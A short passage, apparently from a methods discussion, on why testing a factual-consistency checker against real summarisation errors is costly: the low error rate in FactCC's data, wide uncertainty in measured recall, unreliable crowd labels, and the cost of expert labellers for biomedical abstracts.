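The final and most expensive test uses errors that real systems made. Only about 14% of the summaries in FactCC's development data contained an error. At that rate, a test set of 500 sentences has about 70 errors, and a measured recall of 75% could be 10 points too high or too low. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect a larger set through crowd work, but the workers disagreed so often that the researchers labelled the data themselves. Biomedical abstracts would need expert labellers, whose time is probably better spent on a few hundred real errors than on another thousand edited claims.
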